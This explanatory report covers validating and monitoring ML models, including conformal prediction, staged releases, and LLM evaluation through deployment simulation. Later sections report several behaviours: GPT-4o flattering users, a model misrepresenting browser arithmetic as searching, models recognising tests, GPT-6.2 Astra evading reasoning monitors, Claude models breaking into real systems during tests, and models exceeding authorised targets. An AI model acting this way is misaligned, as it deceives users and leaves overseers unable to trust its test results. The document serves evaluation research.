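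Lee studied models that give a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction chooses the size of each set so that the sets contain the right answer a given share of the time, called the coverage, which here is 90%. For each labelled calibration example, the method adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely answer down to the right one. It then finds the value that 90% of these sums do not exceed. For a new case, it includes answers in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their sum reaches that value. The 90% guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

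The models predicted eight details of supply-chain orders, such as payment terms. Lee trained them on records from before February 2020, used records from February to July 2020 for calibration and validation, and tested them on later records. The table shows average coverage over 50 training runs for six of the eight tasks. The last column, from a separate experiment with ten runs, shows the change in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0.69 when a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and 0.06 when it gives them 99% and 1%.

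| Task | Validation coverage | Test coverage | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | −1.98 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | −1.27 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | +0.47 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | +0.18 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.03 |

A team that watched entropy would have investigated the shipping-point model and felt reassured about the payment-terms model, which was wrong far more often. Standard tests for changes in the data were no more useful. They detected a shift in all eight tasks, including the one with no loss of coverage, and the size of the shift was almost unrelated to that loss.

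An ordinary split by time would not have revealed the problem. When Lee trained models on 2018 data, validated them on the first half of 2019 and tested them on the second half, coverage fell by at most two points. However, the models for shipping conditions and sales group relied most on the sales document number, and hardly any document numbers appeared in both the training and test periods. A model built from decision trees can treat all numbers above its training range alike, and so give a confident answer with no basis. A reviewer could have questioned the use of document numbers, even though nobody could have foreseen the pandemic from 2019 data.

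Lee proposes checking what share of a model's total feature importance belongs to its top feature. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. Lee used these tasks to set a warning threshold of 40%, then applied it to eight other datasets. The threshold flagged one of the two datasets on which coverage fell substantially and gave no false alarms. Two failures are too few to establish a rule, and the measure worked less well for random forests and neural networks.

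The pandemic may not fully explain the drop, since the validation data already covered its first months. The models were also hard to repair. Retraining them every quarter raised coverage by 19 points for shipping conditions, but only from 0.0% to 2.2% for sales group. A method that enlarges the prediction sets after each miss restored much of the coverage for sales group, but its sets contained at least 74% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be useful for most purposes.

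### Shadow runs and staged release

In a shadow run, also called a silent run, a new model receives live inputs, but nobody sees or acts on its predictions. The team can check whether inputs arrive on time and in the right format, and calculate accuracy once the outcomes are known. A shadow run at a hospital would show, for example, how often the blood count is missing when a sepsis model makes a prediction.

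A model run in shadow mode makes predictions that nobody acts on, so it cannot change the outcomes used to judge it. This makes its score easier to interpret than a live model's, but it also means the run cannot show how doctors, customers or fraudsters will respond to the model's predictions. If an older model is still raising alerts during the run, the outcomes also reflect people's reactions to those alerts.

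A staged release exposes a small share of users or sites to the new model first. In a canary release, which is one form, the team sends a few per cent of live traffic to the new version and expands its use if nothing goes wrong. A staged release can reveal some reactions to the model, but this may take a long time.

Suppose a subscription service predicts each day which of 2,000 customers will leave. Its current model is wrong 5% of the time, and a new one is wrong 7% of the time. The service needs about 820 outcomes from the new model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it gives the new model 5% of customers, or 100 a day, the model will make that many predictions in just over eight days. If each outcome takes 37 days to become known, the service can't run the test until about day 45, by which time the new model has made about 90 more errors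 than the current one would have.

If the service had switched every customer at once, it would have detected the problem after about 37 days, but with about 1,500 extra errors. A staged release takes longer to reveal the problem but does much less damage. It may still miss reactions that depend on scale, because fraudsters have little reason to adapt to a model that checks one payment in twenty.

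### How slowly monitoring detects a change

Monitoring after full release can miss small changes for a long time. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that classify users' requests by intent and answer only when confident enough. To simulate a change in the relation between inputs and labels, they turned some of the models' confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Their monitor obtained labels for 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 times. When the change affected 2.5% of the confident correct answers, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

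A small rise in a model's error rate can take months to detect when few cases are labelled. Suppose the rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 540 labelled cases for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the team tests two signals at 40 points in time, it runs 80 tests. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it must make each test stricter, which raises the number of labels needed to about 1,370. If 5% of cases are labelled, a clinic that sees 100 patients a day would need about 27,000 cases, or nine months, to collect that many. With the same stricter test, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% would take only about 100 labels, which the clinic would have after 20 days.

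Detecting a shift does not guarantee that it can be fixed. Priye and colleagues recalibrated their models with new labels, aiming for a precision of at least 90%. When the simulated change affected 5% of confident correct answers, precision returned to 91.3%, but the models answered only about half of all requests. At 10%, no model could meet the target, so the system stopped answering.

### Counterfactual model testing

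While a team waits for labels, it can try to recreate current conditions using older, labeled data. Leest and colleagues developed this approach, called counterfactual model testing, for cases where importance weighting fails because a software fault looks like a change in customers. The team uses system logs to find which inputs are faulty, corrupts the old inputs in the same way, and reweights the old cases to match the current population. It then runs the model on this data and scores its predictions against the known labels.

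Suppose a music service's model is 95% accurate for active customers and 80% accurate for inactive ones. A data join then fails for a random half of customers, replacing their listening histories with zeros. Among those affected, accuracy falls to 70% for active customers and stays at 80% for inactive ones. Meanwhile, the true share of active customers has fallen from 80% to 60%. The team can estimate the new share from the customers whose join succeeded.

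| Conditions recreated on the old data | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old population, join working | 92% |
| Old population, join failing | 82% |
| Current population, join failing | 81.5% |
| Current population, join working | 89% |

The estimated current accuracy is 81.5%, and repairing the join would raise it by 7.5 points. A team that tested the repair on the old population would expect a gain of 10 points. Such estimates help engineers decide which fault to fix first.

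Leest and colleagues simulated faults in real datasets. For missing inputs in a customer dataset, their estimates of the F1 score were off by an average of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming that nothing had changed. Their method was usually the most accurate, but for missing inputs in loan data, assuming no change gave the best estimate of F1.

One study followed a customer model through 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In the sixth week, a join failed for many customers, but repairing it would hardly have helped. Correcting a changed list of payment types would have helped more. In the twelfth week, restoring out-of-date activity records would have lowered the model's F1 score.

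In the eighth week, the share of customers who left almost doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the method missed the fall. None of the simulated faults had caused the fall, and reweighting the old customers did not reproduce it. The team would have had to wait 37 days for the labels before it could see the fall. The method can recreate only changes that leave evidence in the inputs or the logs, and real faults may be harder to identify than simulated ones.

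### Statistical monitoring in health care

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should monitor models with formal tests with known error rates. They say current checks are often manual and irregular, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline in performance. In a review they cite, only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

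They propose testing first for changes in the data and then, if there are any, for a loss of performance. Let M₀ be the model's performance before release, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that doctors consider acceptable. The second test asks whether there is strong evidence against

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ.

If there is, the hospital looks for the patient groups most affected and collects more labels from them.

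It is risky to test performance only when a first test finds that the inputs have changed. That first test can easily miss a real change when there are few cases and many inputs, while with a lot of data almost any difference can be statistically significant, as in Lee's supply-chain tasks. A hospital that can get labels should therefore test performance on a regular schedule, whether or not the inputs appear to have changed.

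The direction of the performance test also matters. Suppose the test raises an alarm only when accuracy has dropped by significantly more than the three points doctors accept, and a model that was right on 90% of 1,000 cases before release is now right on 85% of 500 cases. The measured drop is five points, but its standard error is 1.9 points, so the two-point excess over the limit could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The hospital would need about 2,200 recent labels for the same measured drop to be significant at the 5% level. With only 500, the test raises no alarm, although the data are compatible with a drop of eight points.

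The hospital could instead require evidence that the drop is below three points, so an uncertain result would count as a failure, as it can at a release gate. A good model might then fail because there are too few labels.

Dolin and colleagues regard the shortage of labels as one of the main unsolved problems. One option is to substitute an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days for an outcome at 90 days, which shortens the wait by two months. But if a new discharge policy changes how the two outcomes are related, the monitor may give a false alarm or miss a real decline, and the hospital will not find out until the 90-day outcomes arrive.

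## Language models with open-ended uses

A hospital can list the scanners whose images a diagnostic model will receive, but the developers of ChatGPT cannot list everything that people will ask it, so they have no complete set of domains to hold out in turn. Validation also assumes that the test questions are new to the model. Companies train general-purpose language models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the questions and their answers. A model may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test, which would make its test score a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

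Many requests have no single right answer, so developers often measure how frequently responses show a particular fault, such as a false claim to have searched the web. They can measure only faults that somebody has thought of or noticed.

### Held-out examples, wordings and tasks

Developers who train a language model to follow instructions usually combine datasets for many tasks, such as summarising articles or classifying questions by topic. They insert each example into a prompt template, a fixed wording such as "Summarise this article:". They can then hold out data at several levels.

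| Held out | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Examples | Performance on new inputs for familiar tasks in familiar wordings |
| Prompt templates | Performance on familiar tasks in new wordings |
| Whole tasks | Performance on new kinds of request |

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) compared ways to make models less sensitive to prompt wording. He trained four models on 48 datasets, most with several templates. His validation split contained new examples from the same datasets, in the wordings used for training. His test split contained 11 datasets for tasks absent from training, with their own templates.

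One training method penalized models more when their next-word probabilities depended on how a question was phrased. The two Llama models trained this way had more consistent probabilities than Llama models trained by any other method on the validation split, but not on the new tasks. A developer with only held-out examples would have concluded that the penalty worked, although its effect was limited to the tasks and wordings used in training.

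Consistent probabilities stopped being a useful sign of robustness on the new tasks. On the validation split, training methods that produced more consistent probabilities tended to produce answers whose quality varied less with the wording, with an average rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation fell to 0.13 on the new tasks.

Most of Sadrieh's other conclusions, including the rough ranking of the training methods, were the same on both splits. But training on several templates seemed to help more on the validation split. Models trained that way had already seen the wordings in that split, while models trained on one template per dataset had not. On the new tasks, every wording was new to every model, and the gap narrowed.

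Comparing average scores for each template can hide much of a model's sensitivity to wording. Suppose two templates each give the right answer to 80% of questions, but their errors fall on different questions. Their averages are equal, yet on 40% of questions only one of the two wordings gives the right answer. In Sadrieh's experiments, on average 54% of the variation between wordings of the same question was of this kind, which no overall ranking of templates could explain. A developer should therefore test each question in several wordings and report how often the result changes.

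A template can also turn a held-out task into one of the training tasks. HellaSwag tests whether models can choose the best ending for a passage, but one template turned it into topic classification. Topic classification was a training task, so Sadrieh removed the template. A developer who checked only that the dataset names differed would have missed the overlap.

### Test answers in the training data

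A company that builds on somebody else's language model can rarely inspect all the text used to train it, and that text may include the answers to any public test. Leaked answers were one reason people stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a random 20% of a public test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. A second model that can answer 65% of new questions, and whose training data included none of the test, will appear worse.

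One remedy for leakage is to write new questions after the model's training cutoff. The set has to be fairly large, because a score of 60% on 100 new questions has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and the developer could easily miss an inflation of eight points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points. The new questions also need to be as hard as the old ones, or a difference in scores could reflect difficulty as well as leakage.

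### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not prevent the release.

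Offline evaluations, which score a model's responses to prepared prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable A/B test results.

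The trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judged A/B tests partly by the same kind of feedback it had used to train the update. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and OpenAI used similar ratings, usage patterns and side-by-side preferences to judge the tests. If people tend to approve of responses that agree with them, training on their ratings will make a model more agreeable, and this will look like an improvement in a trial based on ratings. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

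By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. In September 2026 it blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour.

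Better validation would probably have caught the fault. A few hundred prompts in which users proposed something rash, or were plainly wrong, could have shown whether the new version agreed more often than the old one. But the way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI says that asking it for deeply personal advice had become more common over the previous year, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

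### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already runs a popular service can take its test prompts from actual use. OpenAI researchers wrote about this approach in 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave it a detailed test the following year. They call it deployment simulation, and it works as follows:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying information.
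2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of fault.
4. Another language model, acting as a grader, counts how often each known fault occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

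The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of fault. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they updated their software after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a fault actually occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a forecast off by that factor would be either 15 or about 6.7 times in 100,000.

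Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with two alternatives. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had caused trouble before, and covered only faults involving disallowed content. The other used each fault's rate with the previous model as its forecast. The table shows how often simulation gave the more accurate rate for GPT-5.4.

| Simulation compared with | Faults whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Other faults |
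|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| The previous model's rate | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Simulation was most useful where behaviour had changed, which is where a developer most needs a warning. It correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases of large changes across the releases, compared with seven of 13 for challenging prompts. But a developer does not know before release which rates will change, and over all 20 faults, simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change.

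The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because this test used the correct model and user messages, any remaining difference had to come mainly from the replay software, which turned out to be the source of most of the largest errors. Without these errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

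Better software cannot correct for a change in what people ask. A more capable model may attract new uses that are missing from old conversations, just as patients at a new hospital may be missing from a diagnostic model's validation data. The study also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so its forecasts may not apply to them.

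### Agents and outside auditors

Replay is harder when a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files. Letting an unreleased model repeat such work on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to imitate the responses of the files, programs and websites.

To test the imitation, a judge model compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 11.6% of cases at first, and in 49.5% when the imitating model could consult extra material, such as the original record of the task and a copy of the code from that time. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. However, both the judge and the imitating model were based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have identified the simulated continuation more often.

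Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

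Sheahan and Carroll found that the public data worked much less well for faults linked to agents, with errors for six such faults about 37 times as large as for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages. An auditor could use WildChat to check ordinary chat behaviour, but would need other data to check a coding agent.

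### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations is that they look like real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of the records in each group of ordinary tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called "solution.py".

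A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not change its behaviour. The researchers therefore also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In tests for scheming, 26.8% of these records contained explicit reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-5.2 identified 99.9% of the records as tests when asked, but its reasoning never mentioned an alignment evaluation. Recognising the test probably matters little in this case, because a model cannot solve a hard problem simply by behaving well.

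It matters more in tests of honesty or restraint. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Suppose a model shows a fault in 2% of the conversations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the fault's rate in use is 1.9%. The measured rate depends on how often the model recognises the tests:

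| Version | Tests recognised | Measured fault rate | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| New | 90% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The new version appears five times safer, although users would notice no difference.

Language models' awareness of being tested can rise quickly during training. In one training run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, signs of this awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late version.

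OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard or impossible tasks would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the released product, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. However, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found more awareness of being tested when it ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to the AI news publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

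The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In its announcement of the model, OpenAI says it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If recognising a test lowers the measured fault rate, similar scores could hide somewhat worse behaviour in use. Better evasion of monitors also weakens replay, because graders rely on the written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception.

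### Simulations connected to the internet

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its cybersecurity tests had involved real targets. Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but the test systems had live internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which models had reached outside organisations' live systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

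In a September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

These runs are weak evidence about how Claude would respond to an openly criminal request, because a model that breaks into a system it was told is simulated might refuse to attack one described as real. They are better evidence of how it handles a false description of its surroundings, which also matters in deployment because an attacker could tell a model that a real company's network is only an exercise.

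Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but this is not the models' rate of misbehaviour. Many of the runs may have given the model no route to an outside system or no reason to look for one. To estimate the rate, an evaluator would have to count only the runs in which such a break-in was possible. Anthropic had to search so many records because a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including any of the three incidents.

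Developers can turn incidents like these into new tests. OpenAI did this after failures during internal use of a model built for long tasks, and says that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production. It also recommends that tests match the length of real tasks, since a series of individually harmless steps can cause harm.

### Faults too rare to appear in testing

If a fault occurs independently with probability p in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in n test prompts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, this gives:

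| Test prompts | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs about ten times in every million uses. When a test of n prompts finds no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. Finding no faults in 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a rate of about 3,000 per million uses.

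Comparing two versions takes even more data. Suppose an update doubles the rate from one to two cases per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer would need about 1.9 million prompts for each version. OpenAI says its replay experiments could not be expected to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Testing the riskiest prompts more heavily can reduce the number of tests needed. If a fault occurs in one in 100,000 conversations, and only in a type that makes up 0.1% of use, its rate within that type is one in 100. About 300 conversations of that type would give a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer can multiply the measured rate by 0.001 to get the overall rate, the same correction used in importance weighting. But this works only if somebody knows which conversations are risky, and it doesn't detect faults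 in other types of conversation.

Developers can also forecast severe failures from near misses. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. The developer estimates the probability p that each test prompt will produce a harmful response, even if none has occurred, and converts p to a score, −log(−log p). The method assumes that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. The developer fits a line to the highest test scores and extends it to rarer prompts.

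Suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. A line through these two points predicts a chance of about 13% for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 and 26% for the riskiest in a million. In practice, the developer would fit the line to more points, such as the ten highest scores.

The forecast fails if the trend stops being linear or if the riskiest kind of prompt is missing from the test set. If that kind makes up one prompt in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million uses will include about 100. The model's responses to other prompts may not indicate how it would respond to this kind.

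Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risks for all 11 language models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They propose training the model itself so that its highest risks follow the line more closely. This cut the average squared forecast error by a factor of 60 in an artificial password game and by a factor of 14 in a simple artificial world with traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The results are promising, but a developer using this method would still need test prompts similar to the riskiest ones in deployment, or evidence that the improvement carries over to kinds of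 prompt absent from both training and testing.
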